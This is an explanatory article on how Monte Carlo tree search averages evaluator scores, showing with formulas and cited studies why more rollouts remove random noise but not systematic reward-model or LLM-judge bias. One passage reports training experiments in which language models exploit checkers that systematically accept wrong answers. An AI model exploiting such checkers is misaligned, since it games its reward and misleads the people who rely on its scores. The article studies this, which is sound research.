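# Why averaging rollouts removes random evaluation noise but not systematic reward-model error

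## How Monte Carlo tree search uses a learned evaluator

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for planning a series of decisions, such as moves in a game. A program simulates many possible continuations from the current position, scores the point where each one stops, and takes the action whose continuations scored best on average. Researchers first developed MCTS for the board game Go, and it became famous through AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It has since been used for much more than games. In *Beyond Games*, Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023) reviewed 129 papers that combine MCTS with neural networks for tasks such as planning chemical syntheses, routing circuits and rescheduling trains.

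The quality of a Monte Carlo tree search is limited by the accuracy of its scores. Sometimes a score is the real result, such as a win or loss in a game. Very often now, it comes from a reward model, a trained network that predicts how good a position is and stands in for the true reward. These predictions are wrong for some positions. Averaging many of them reduces random errors but not systematic ones, because of how the search collects its scores.

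### One iteration of the search

The search tree begins as a single node, the root, which represents the current position. Every other node is a position reachable from the root, and each edge is an action. A leaf is a node with no children yet, which is different from a terminal node, where the game is over. The program repeats four steps (selection, expansion, evaluation and backup) until it has used up its search budget, the computation allowed for one decision. Each pass through these steps is called a simulation, or rollout.

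In the selection step the program walks down from the root, choosing an action at each node. It should spend most of its effort on actions that look good, but an action can look bad merely because its first few simulations went badly. The usual rule for striking this balance, UCB1, comes from the mathematics of slot machines. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied a gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts and wants to waste as few plays as possible on the inferior ones. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, carried the rule over to trees by treating every node as its own row of machines. At position s, the program takes the action a with the largest value of

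Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average score of the simulations that have taken action a from s so far. N(s) is the number of times the program has visited s, N(s, a) is the number of those visits on which it took a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. In the version that Auer and colleagues analysed, scores lie between 0 and 1 and c is √2.

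The square-root term is an allowance for uncertainty, roughly how far the true value could still lie above the average given the number of samples so far. Suppose actions A and B have averages of 0.55 and 0.45 after 100 visits to their parent. If A has had 60 of those visits and B 40, the allowances are 0.39 and 0.48. The totals are then 0.94 and 0.93, so A gets the next simulation. If the split were 65 to 35, the totals would be 0.93 and 0.96, and B would get it. B continues to get simulations, but its share shrinks. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected number of plays of an inferior machine is at most 8 ln n / Δ² plus a small constant, where n is the total number of plays and Δ is the gap in true value. The bound rises quickly for small gaps. With a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 plays, it is about 9,200.

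Selection ends at a leaf, and expansion then adds to the tree. Most programs add one node per iteration. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method's variants, describes this as a practical compromise supported by experiments in many games. Other programs add all of the leaf's children at once. In the evaluation step, the new position gets a score R from an evaluator, which can be anything from the rules of the game to a neural network.

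Backup carries R up the path that the simulation took and updates each node on the way:

Q ← (N · Q + R) / (N + 1), and then N ← N + 1

This update keeps a running mean, and it is the only step in MCTS that averages scores. If an action has nine visits and an average of 0.50, a new score of 1 raises its average to 0.55. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) state formally in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that the update gives each position the average reward of every simulation that passed through it. In two-player games, the program also flips the sign of the score at alternate levels, since what is good for one side is bad for the other.

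When the budget runs out, the program plays the root action with either the highest average or the most visits. The choice seems to matter little. *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (James, Konidaris and Rosman, 2017) uses the most-visited action and cites earlier tests that found hardly any difference.

### Three ways to score a leaf

When a simulation reaches a terminal node, the rules of the game determine who won, so the score contains no evaluator error. But Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so from an early position, no tree that a computer can build reaches the end of the game along more than a tiny fraction of the possible lines.

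A random playout evaluates a leaf by playing quick, random moves for both sides until the game ends, then recording the result. The result is genuine, but it comes from a badly played game. It is surprising that this works at all, and James and colleagues suggest that it does because an evaluator only has to rank the actions correctly, even if their values are wrong. Their simplest example is a walk along positions numbered 0 to N, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the walk ends at N. With N = 10, the true value of position 5 is −5. A walker who steps left or right at random takes 80 steps on average, so random playouts put the value at −80. For position 6, the true value is −4 and the playouts give −68. These estimates are far too low, but they still rank position 6 above position 5, so a program that uses them walks the right way. They also found that random play ranks actions less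 reliably as neighbouring positions come to behave more differently. Chess has many such positions, where a single reply refutes a move and random play will usually miss it.

With a learned model, the simulation stops at the leaf. The program feeds the position to a network and uses the prediction as R, with no playout. (Older chess programs also stop early, but they score the position with a formula that experts wrote and tuned by hand.)

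Learned evaluators replaced playouts because they were far more accurate for the same computing time. The decisive evidence came from AlphaGo, which used both kinds of scoring (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Better moves improve playouts, but choosing good moves was slow. AlphaGo's strong move-choosing network needed 3 milliseconds per move, so a playout of 150 moves would take almost half a second if the moves ran one after another. The fast substitute needed only 2 microseconds per move, but it matched the human expert's move just 24% of the time, against 57% for the strong network. The value network avoided this tradeoff by predicting the winner directly. It was consistently more accurate than playouts with the fast substitute, and a single call came close to the accuracy of playouts with AlphaGo's strongest network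 while using 15,000 times less computation.

Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo scored each leaf by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one fast playout. This version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used either alone, though the version with only the value network still beat every other Go program of the day. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no playouts (DeepMind, 2017). Outside games, learned value functions are also more common than playouts guided by a learned policy. Kemmerling and colleagues counted 54 uses of the former to score leaves and 26 of the latter.

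### What the search optimises once a model keeps score

A learned evaluator approximates its training target, which is often itself only an approximation of a position's true value. AlphaGo's value network, for example, learned to predict who would win when one particular network played both sides, not who would win under perfect play. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised results, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Training on 30 million positions, each from a separate game, nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.226 and 0.234. The small gap shows only that the network had stopped memorising, and it could still misestimate the value of a whole class of positions in the same way in both the training and the new data.

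Using a learned evaluator changes what the search optimizes. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for decision problems of limited length, the chance of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. This guarantee applies to the rewards the program actually receives, though people often quote it as if it covered any MCTS program. Suppose that every simulation stops after ten moves and a model scores the position reached. The theorem then applies to a new ten-move game whose reward is the model's prediction, and with enough simulations the program will find the best action in that game. Whether that action is also the best one in the real game depends entirely on the model, because none of the four steps compares the model's prediction with a true result.

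*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. Its network scores ordinary leaves, but when a simulation reaches a terminal node, the score comes from the rules of the game. Real results therefore enter the average near the end of a game, but practically none do in the opening.

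### Four things that more computation can buy

"More search" can mean spending extra computation on any of four different things, and not specifying which causes a lot of confusion about evaluator error.

The search can spend compute on scoring the same leaf again. This is useful with random playouts, since each playout from a position may end differently. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested both a single playout per leaf and the average that a very large number of playouts would give, which varies less. Calling an ordinary neural network again is no help, because it returns the same number for the same position. AlphaGo Zero partly avoided this problem by randomly rotating or reflecting the board before each evaluation, which doesn't change the position under Go's rules but gave slightly different values. In an early test on a sailing problem, Kocsis and Szepesvári deliberately used an evaluator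 with fixed errors. They shifted the correct value of each state by a random amount of up to 10% and kept that shift for the whole run, so repeat calls would have returned the same wrong value.

Simulations can also sample more leaves under an action. Standard MCTS with a network uses many of its simulations this way, since each new one normally ends at a position not yet in the tree. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, so the average for a frequently visited move covered hundreds of different positions, and its designers expected the network's errors on them to largely cancel. This relies on a different assumption from averaging hundreds of scores of one position, and it can fail for different reasons.

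A search can also use computation to consider more actions. No Go program searches all 250 moves equally. AlphaGo replaced the square-root term of UCB1 with a bonus proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), where P(s, a) is the probability that a network trained on expert games assigns to the move, so moves that experts seldom play receive few visits. Rules of this kind are the most common choice in the papers that Kemmerling and colleagues reviewed. Some programs exclude unlikely actions altogether. One planner for chemical synthesis keeps only the most probable actions, up to a combined probability of 0.995 and a maximum of 50. Loosening such a limit can let the search find good actions it would otherwise miss, but it also increases the number of actions that the evaluator may score wrongly.

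Finally, the program can search deeper. The evaluator then scores positions nearer the end of the game, where its errors may be smaller or larger, and more simulations reach terminal nodes, which give real results. But since the 1980s researchers have known of artificial games in which deeper search leads to worse moves, and Nguyen and Ramanujan found the same in MCTS.

The user of an ordinary MCTS program sets only the number of simulations per move, not each of these four separately. The selection rule then determines whether the next simulation adds another leaf under a favoured action, tries a less-explored one, or extends a line deeper. So a finding that ten times the simulations made the program stronger (or weaker) doesn't show which of the four caused the change.

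### Two actions, 0.1 apart

In the example of A and B, 0.55 and 0.45 are now the true values. Under good play A wins 55% of the time and B 45%, so A is the right choice. Auer and colleagues used this pair as one of their hard test cases because the gap is small and individual results vary a lot. The program has no access to the true values, only to scores from an imperfect evaluator, and it will choose whichever action ends up with the higher average score.

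A learned evaluator can be wrong in more than one way. Its scores may vary randomly, so that move A gets 0.3 on one simulation and 0.8 on the next. They may also be steady but too high for move B, perhaps because B leads to positions that resemble wins in the training data but aren't wins. After ten simulations, the two errors can look identical because either can put B ahead. Over ten thousand simulations, averaging removes most of the random error but not the systematic one.

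## Random noise and systematic error under averaging

Move B can finish ahead of the better move A through luck or through a fault in the evaluator, and a short formula separates the two. Let v be the true value of an action. Each rollout through that action returns a score

X = v + b + e

Here b is the bias, which is the same on every rollout, and e is the noise, a fresh random draw on each rollout with mean zero and standard deviation s (roughly, the typical size of a draw). Measurement science makes the same distinction. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as the component of error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably.

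X can also mix real and predicted reward. *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries et al., 2026) describes modern programs that add the rewards received along the path to a network's prediction of all later reward, so X also includes the prediction's error.

### The error of an average

Take the mean of N scores for one action. The bias passes through unchanged, since the mean of N copies of b is b. The noise shrinks. Variances of independent draws add, so the sum of N draws has variance Ns², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves s²/N. Writing X̄ for the mean score and ē for the mean noise, the expected squared error is

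E[(X̄ − v)²] = b² + 2b·E[ē] + E[ē²] = b² + s²/N

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero. By the law of large numbers, as N grows, the average converges to the mean of whatever is being sampled, which here is v + b rather than the true value v.

With b = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 0.50 after one rollout, 0.071 after 100, 0.052 after 1,000 and 0.050 after 10,000. The last 9,000 rollouts reduce the error by only about 0.002. The two terms are equal when N = s²/b², which is 100 rollouts here. After that, more sampling cannot reduce the mean squared error by more than half.

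Adding rollouts has diminishing returns even without any bias. The standard deviation of the average of N rollouts is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of a single rollout, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts and gaining one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1996 paper reposted in 2025, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) faced this problem in backgammon, where the dice make every rollout different. Good candidate moves often differ by only about 0.01 points in expected value. They estimated that separating such moves takes 10,000 or more rollouts per candidate, or hundreds of thousands for one decision with 20 legal moves. Dropping hopeless candidates early reduced the total per decision to tens of thousands.

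They also tried stopping each rollout after 7 or 11 steps and letting a neural network predict the result. This was at least ten times faster, partly because the rollouts were shorter and partly because a prediction made after a few dice throws varies much less than a final result. The moves were somewhat worse than full rollouts would give, presumably because the network's estimates were biased. The formula shows when truncation reduces the overall error. Suppose full rollouts have no bias and s = 0.5, while truncated ones have b = 0.05 and s = 0.1. Truncated rollouts then have a smaller mean squared error than the same number of full ones if there are fewer than 96, and a larger one if there are more.

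Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, reasoned that variance hardly matters when there are many simulations, so a playout policy should have low bias even if it plays badly. They illustrated this with an artificial game of 100 alternating moves that starts from an even position. In one version, the simulated players are strong but unequal, losing an average of 0.1 and 0.2 points per move. In the other, both players are weak and lose an average of 0.5 points per move. The strong pair's average result is 5 points away from the true value of zero, while the weak pair's mistakes cancel on average but scatter the results widely. The mean squared error of a single simulation is similar for both, at 27.5 for the strong pair and 25 for the weak pair. Averaging 30 simulations reduces it to 25.1 for the strong pair and 0.8 for the weak pair.

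The same thing happened in real games of Go on a 5×5 board. A policy trained purely for strength over 100,000 games had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 947 when it chose moves by itself, compared with 719 for a policy trained for balance. When each policy supplied the playouts for a simple Monte Carlo search, the search using the balanced policy was stronger, with a rating of 1367 compared with 1159.

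### When the formula applies

The derivation assumed that the noise has mean zero, has finite variance and is independent from one rollout to the next. Scores between 0 and 1 always have finite variance. Independence is more fragile. If every pair of noise terms has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

and it never falls below ρs². With ρ = 0.1, a thousand scores carry about as much information as ten independent ones. A disturbance that affects all the rollouts in one decision therefore acts as a bias in that decision, even if the next decision gets a new draw.

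Simulations in MCTS aren't independent, because earlier scores determine where later simulations go. For a version of the search with fixed depth H, *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) proves that the error still splits into a fixed part and a part that shrinks with more simulations. After n simulations, the mean estimate at the root is within a term of order n^(η−1) of the value that an exhaustive search to the same depth would compute from the same leaf evaluator, where η is a constant below 1. That value can differ from the true one by up to γ^H·ε₀ regardless of n, where ε₀ is the evaluator's largest error and γ is the discount applied at each step.

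A mean squared error describes what happens on average. To limit the chance of an unusually large miss, the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent scores between 0 and 1 and any distance t,

P( |X̄ − (v + b)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nt²)

With 1,000 rollouts, the chance that the average lies 0.05 or more from v + b is at most 1.3%. With 2,000, it is below 0.01%. The bound is centred on v + b, so a program that computes error bars from the spread of its own scores will report a narrow interval around a wrong number. The convergence proof in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error, but has to assume a limit on the bias of the learned value function.

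Removing the systematic error b requires information that the evaluator doesn't already contain. For example, *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Liu and Beam, 2025) adds a doubly robust estimator to the ordinary average. The estimator starts from a predicted value and corrects it with the rewards that simulations received, weighted by how likely the policy of interest was to take the same actions. It is unbiased if either the weights or the value predictions are right. But if a reward model supplied the rewards, the corrected estimate still includes that model's bias.

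### Choosing between two actions

A decision depends on the difference between two averages. Let D be the true gap between A and B, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, and let d be the relative bias, the evaluator's bias for B minus its bias for A. With N rollouts each, A's average minus B's has mean D − d. Each average contributes a variance of s²/N, so the difference has standard deviation s·√(2/N). The program chooses correctly when the difference is positive, and the chance of that is

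P(correct) = Φ( √(N/2) · (D − d) / s )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula is exact for normal noise and a good approximation for other noise once N is fairly large. The table uses s = 0.5, which is close to the standard deviation of a win-or-loss result when the odds are near even.

| Relative bias d | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
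| −0.05 (favours A) | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 67% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 59% | 76% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 41% | 24% | 1% |

More rollouts make the right choice nearly certain when D − d is positive and the wrong choice nearly certain when it is negative. A program with d = 0.15 therefore chooses correctly more often after 10 rollouts than after 1,000, because with only 10, noise sometimes puts A, the right choice, ahead.

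This is not visible in the scores. In the bottom row, B leads by 0.05 on average. As N increases from 1,000 to 10,000, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.022 to 0.007, so B's lead grows from about two standard deviations to about seven, exactly as it would if B really were better by 0.05.

The formula also suggests that Tesauro and Galperin's 10,000 rollouts are closer to a minimum. A backgammon game is worth at least one point to the winner, so s is about 1 or more in an even position. With D = 0.01 and s = 1, averaging 10,000 rollouts per move identifies the better of two moves only 76% of the time.

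MCTS doesn't divide its rollouts equally. For unequal counts, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is s·√(1/N_A + 1/N_B), and the less-visited action contributes most of the uncertainty. Unequal counts change how fast the probabilities approach their limits but not the limits themselves, provided both actions keep getting visits.

### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

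An evaluator that adds 0.2 to every score is biased, but the bias is harmless because d, the difference in bias between the options, is zero. In the random walk that James and colleagues analysed, playouts undervalued the two positions by 75 and 64 points. The worse position was undervalued more, so the bias widened the gap between them.

Constant offsets are common when a language model does the scoring. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A judge's general harshness doesn't affect which option wins if the same judge scores every option, but it matters a great deal if different judges score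 different options or if an essay has to pass a fixed mark.

However, the harshness varied between essays. Sunkavalli tested this on four sets of English essays, each scored by two human raters. Sunkavalli used one rater's scores to sort the essays by quality and the other's to measure the models' error, so that one rater's mistakes couldn't create the pattern. On two sets, all 11 models tested were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such effect, and the fourth showed the reverse. When judges compress the scale like this, the better option loses more points than the worse one, so d is positive and the measured gap is smaller than the true gap.

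If the relative bias is smaller than the true gap, the right action still has the higher expected score, but the program needs more rollouts to identify it. With d = 0.05, the effective gap is half the true gap. The required N grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the program needs four times as many rollouts. For a 95% chance of choosing A, the number rises from about 135 rollouts per action to about 540.

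One-sided errors are harder to place. Consider a checker that marks each attempt as right or wrong, never rejects a correct one, but accepts 20% of failures at random. The errors are unpredictable, yet they all push upwards, so their mean isn't zero. Under the definitions above, the mean belongs in b and only the scatter around it is noise. Let f be the rate of false positives and g the rate of false negatives. An action with true success rate v then has an average score of

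f + (1 − f − g) · v

With f = 0.2 and g = 0, A averages 0.64 and B averages 0.56. Both averages are too high, and more rollouts won't correct them, but the order is right and the gap has only shrunk from 0.10 to 0.08. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, gives the same scaling factor, 1 − f − g, for the training signal from such a checker.

The survey defines random and systematic error differently. An error is random if, given the true result, it doesn't depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. By this definition, the uniform 20% error is random even though its mean isn't zero. This distinction is useful for choosing between actions. If the checker never errs on A but accepts some of B's failures because of how they look, a false-positive rate just above 18% puts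 B ahead.

Experiments on training language models support the distinction between random and systematic error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained two models on math problems, using deliberately faulty checkers to grade their answers. Randomly flipping the checkers' verdicts slowed training but left final performance about the same, as did a systematic fault that rejected correct answers written in English. Faults that systematically accepted wrong answers made performance stall or collapse, depending on what triggered the fault. The size of the effect won't carry over directly to a fixed set of rollouts, because training gives a model many chances to learn which wrong answers a checker accepts and a fixed set doesn't.

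### Asking the same evaluator again

An ordinary trained network returns the same value each time it evaluates a given position, so s = 0 and all of the error is in b. AlphaGo Zero adds a little variation by rotating and reflecting the board, but a square board has only eight such orientations, so further repetition doesn't help once the program has averaged all eight.

A language model used as a judge falls between a playout and a fixed network because it draws the words of its verdict at random, but a setting called temperature controls how freely it draws them. Temperature mainly changes the size of the random noise, s. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge scored each of 30 responses five times. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, while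 the ranking of the responses by mean score stayed essentially as accurate. Sunkavalli likewise found that a judge's average harshness changed by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 between temperatures 0 and 0.7.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often repeated verdicts flipped. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from rounding and from how the provider's servers group requests.

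Whether repeated judging is worthwhile depends on the size of s relative to b. In Sunkavalli's essay scores, differences between repeated calls made up 7.8% of the total variance, and differences in harshness between judges made up 16.7%. Repeated scores typically varied by about 43 points. For the harshest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, this variation and the bias of 189 points combine to give a typical error of 194 points for one call. Averaging infinitely many calls would reduce that only to 189. (The judge's actual error was larger, because it also misjudged individual essays.) *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about student conversations. Repeated calls agreed so closely (kappa of 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect agreement) that combining them could improve the scores only slightly.

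*Rating Roulette* (2025), by contrast, found that the majority verdict of three runs was more accurate than a single run on average, and that switching off sampling made the judges worse. These results are compatible. If a judge is right 60% of the time on some question, a majority of three independent runs is right 65% of the time, but if it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting therefore helps overall when the judge is usually right on enough of the questions where its verdict varies. With sampling switched off (temperature 0), a judge follows one likely line of wording and may reach a different verdict from the average over many, so it is in effect a different evaluator with its own bias.

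### What counts as random depends on what is redrawn

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on which part of the process will be repeated. According to *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, from the US national standards institute NIST, a random component may become a systematic one, or the reverse, when someone uses the same quantity in a different way.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, describe a mail-order company that predicts future profit from its customers using a model of their behaviour estimated from past sales. The company can keep the model fixed and simulate more customers, which averages out the randomness in individual purchases. It can also collect new data and estimate the model again, which shows how much the model depended on the particular data used. In a follow-up paper, *Bias and Variance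 Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) point out that averaging over more simulated customers does not reduce the variation that comes from estimating the model on different data.

The 2004 paper measured that variation using the records of a company with about 1.72 million customers. The researchers divided the data into segments and estimated a model from each one. Expected profit per customer was $5.88 on the full data. The estimates from different segments had a standard deviation of $0.35 with 0.66 million transactions per segment, and still $0.16 with 16 million. If the company simulated a billion customers with one of these models, it would get a very precise estimate of the profit that model predicts, but the estimate would still contain the model's error.

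Reward models vary between training runs in the same way. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning agreed more, and they tended to overrate the same outputs. Averaging over fine-tuning runs therefore does not remove errors from the shared pretraining. A search program normally uses one trained network, so errors from both pretraining and fine-tuning are part of b for every rollout.

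Using several judges makes some of this error random again. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of an average score into noise, which shrinks as the evaluation collects more data, and judge bias, which shrinks only as the number of different judges K grows. If the judges come from a panel of K_tot, the second part is

(σ²/K) · (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

where σ² is the variance of bias across the panel. It reaches zero when every member has taken part. But the calculation measures each judge's bias from the panel's own average, so an error that all the judges share never enters the formula.

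A claim that a system tolerates noise may not extend to systematic error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code while corrupting the test results they learned from. Some runs corrupted each test independently, and others corrupted all of a program's tests, or a whole group of attempts, together. But every run redrew the corruption each time training returned to a problem. According to the paper, these experiments don't model a checker's persistent blind spots, so they support the title's claim only for errors that are redrawn.

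Tree search also varies the position being scored, so an error that is fixed at each leaf can still differ between simulations. How much of that error averages out depends on whether the errors at neighbouring leaves have a common cause.

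## Averaging across different positions: what cancels and what is lost

Suppose a network scores one Go position 0.2 too high and a similar position 0.1 too low. Scoring either position again gives the same error, but the average of the two scores is only 0.05 too high. Scattered errors like these are fixed for each position but vary without pattern from one position to the next, so a search can reduce them only by averaging over different positions.

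Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, compared running more playouts from each leaf with adding new leaves in the board game Mancala. They fixed the total number of random playouts per move and varied how many went to each leaf. With a total of 20,000, for example, two playouts per leaf allowed 10,000 leaves and four allowed 5,000. The program played best with one playout per leaf, which allowed the most leaves. Cancellation is probably only part of the reason, since playouts from a larger tree also start nearer the end of the game, where random play predicts the result better.

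### How much a thousand leaves are worth

The formula for correlated noise also applies to scattered errors, with different leaves in place of repeated scores. Let M leaves have errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors at any two of them. The variance of their sum consists of M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρs², one for each ordered pair, so the variance of their mean is

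Var = [M·s² + M(M − 1)·ρs²] / M² = s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Each leaf's error behaves like the sum of a part shared by all the leaves, with variance ρs², and a part specific to that leaf, with variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging removes the leaf-specific parts but leaves the shared part unchanged, as it does a bias.

The effective number of independent leaves is the number of unrelated errors that would give the same variance:

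M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent leaves never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the limit is 5. Ten leaves are then equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred to 4.8, and a thousand to 4.98.

In a real tree, two leaves that differ only in their last move probably have more similar errors than two whose paths split at the root. The formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. So when a search puts most of its simulations into one line of play, each new leaf reduces the error of the average less than it would if the simulations were spread out.

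When the program compares actions A and B, errors common to both cancel. If κ is the correlation between a leaf under A and a leaf under B, the difference has variance

2s² · (ρ − κ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With a true gap of 0.1, normally distributed errors with s = 0.2, and 1,000 leaves under each action, the program chooses correctly in 78% of positions when ρ = 0.2 and κ = 0. Raising κ to 0.15 increases this to 94%, and with no correlation the program practically always chooses correctly. These percentages are taken across positions. Within any one position the errors are fixed, so if their common part puts the wrong action ahead, running the search again won't help.

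### AlphaZero's argument for averaging

For decades the strongest chess programs used minimax search, which assumes best play by both sides. A position is worth as much as its best child when the program is to move, and as little as its worst child when the opponent is. (Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer faster by skipping lines that cannot affect it.) Chess programs built on MCTS had been much weaker. AlphaZero's designers, Silver and colleagues, gave a reason why averaging might nevertheless suit a neural network:

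1. A deep network can represent far more about a position than the linear formulas in older programs, but it may also make spurious errors.
2. MCTS averages the network's scores over a whole subtree.
3. The errors tend to cancel in that average.
4. Minimax instead carries the biggest errors up to the root.

The argument's weak point is its claim that errors cancel. Cancellation requires errors that average to zero over the subtree and are largely independent, but neighbouring positions are similar, so the network is likely to make similar errors in them. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports that the networks of Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, sometimes fail to detect whether a large group of stones is in atari, meaning one move from capture. It suggests that the networks learned many rules of thumb that nearly always work, rather than a general method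 of counting. A large group can stay on the board for many moves, so a network that misreads it may do so at hundreds of leaves, and averaging those leaves preserves the mistake.

AlphaZero also lacks one source of variety that AlphaGo Zero had, random rotations and reflections of the board. Chess doesn't have these symmetries, so any cancellation has to come from scoring different positions. Published measurements of ρ for such networks seem to be lacking, so it's hard to know how much error cancels.

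The claim about minimax is also too strong, because an overrated leaf reaches the root only if, at every opponent's turn on the way up, all the other replies look even worse for the opponent. Jones worked out a simple case in *Minimax, noisy evaluations, PUCT*, a post on a chess programming forum. Every position has two moves and a true value of zero, and the leaves have independent, symmetric errors. As the tree gets deeper, the minimax value at the root approaches the 61.8th percentile of the leaf errors. For normal errors this is about 0.30s, whereas the largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2s. (If the opponent makes the last move in the tree, the root value is 0.30s too low instead of too high.) Averaging is more accurate here, since an average would approach the correct value of zero, but minimax's error is modest and would be the same for every move searched to the same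 depth.

AlphaZero's results are consistent with its designers' argument but do not test it. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading alpha-beta program, and its strength rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did. But the two programs also differed in their evaluators, hardware and how they chose moves to explore.

### The same evaluator with different backups

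Ramanujan and Selman tested the effect of the backup directly in Mancala by changing it while keeping the evaluator the same. They replaced the playouts with a simple score, the difference in captured stones. One version of MCTS averaged these scores, and the other backed up the value of the best child for the player to move. The second version won roughly 55% to 63% of the matches between them at budgets of up to about 25,000 nodes.

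With random playouts, averaging was better at nodes with few visits and minimax was better at nodes with many, as Rémi Coulom had found in Go in 2006. A single playout, unlike a single stone count, carries little information, so when several children have one playout each, the highest score mostly reflects luck.

*Minimax Strikes Back* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2020) makes a similar comparison with neural networks in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It tests the same three networks with different search methods by playing each combination against Mohex 2.0, a former champion program. One method, best-first minimax, repeatedly extends whichever line currently looks best. The table gives win rates over 500 games with 10 seconds per move.

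| Search method | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first minimax, plays the most-selected move | 40% | 51% | 34% |
| Best-first minimax, plays the highest-valued move | 36% | 47% | 28% |
| MCTS, best of six exploration settings | 28% | 38% | 29% |
| Alpha-beta | 28% | 30% | 16% |

Best-first minimax did better than MCTS with two of the networks and about equally well with the third, while alpha-beta never did better than MCTS. Alpha-beta and best-first minimax use the same backup but examine different positions, so the backup can't be the whole explanation. The methods in the top two rows build the same tree, but the first chooses its move by a kind of vote, playing the one that led most often during the search. This gained 4 to 6 points with every network, so minimax also seems to benefit from some smoothing of its scores.

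A much larger comparison, Cohen-Solal's *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025), covered 22 games, with about 2,700 matches per method and game. Each method played a common opponent, with scores ranging from −100% (all losses) to +100% (all wins). With the same learned evaluators, best-first minimax averaged −34%, alpha-beta −54% and MCTS −77%. All the averages are negative partly because the opponent could evaluate positions in parallel and these programs couldn't. The gap between MCTS and best-first minimax was smallest in Go on a 9×9 board, where MCTS scored −26% and best-first minimax −23%, a difference within the margin of error.

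These results are strong evidence against a general rule that learned evaluators need averaging, but weaker evidence about AlphaZero. Cohen-Solal trained the evaluators with a minimax method, which may favour minimax in play, and gave the programs equal time rather than equal numbers of evaluations. The MCTS program also had no policy network to suggest moves, and AlphaZero's search depends heavily on one.

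Backing up the mean and backing up the maximum are both biased, even when every individual score is right on average. Bnaya, Palombo and colleagues (2015), in *Confidence Backup Updates for Aggregating MDP State Values in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, point out that a mean includes the results of actions that a good player would never take, while a maximum can pick an action whose few results were lucky. Their compromise backs up the best child among those with above-average values and results that vary less than the parent's. If there are none, it backs up the mean. They tested it on a sailing problem by randomly changing each reward by up to a set percentage. When that limit was 70% or higher, the compromise was more accurate than either simple rule once the search had run long enough. At lower limits, the simple rules were more accurate.

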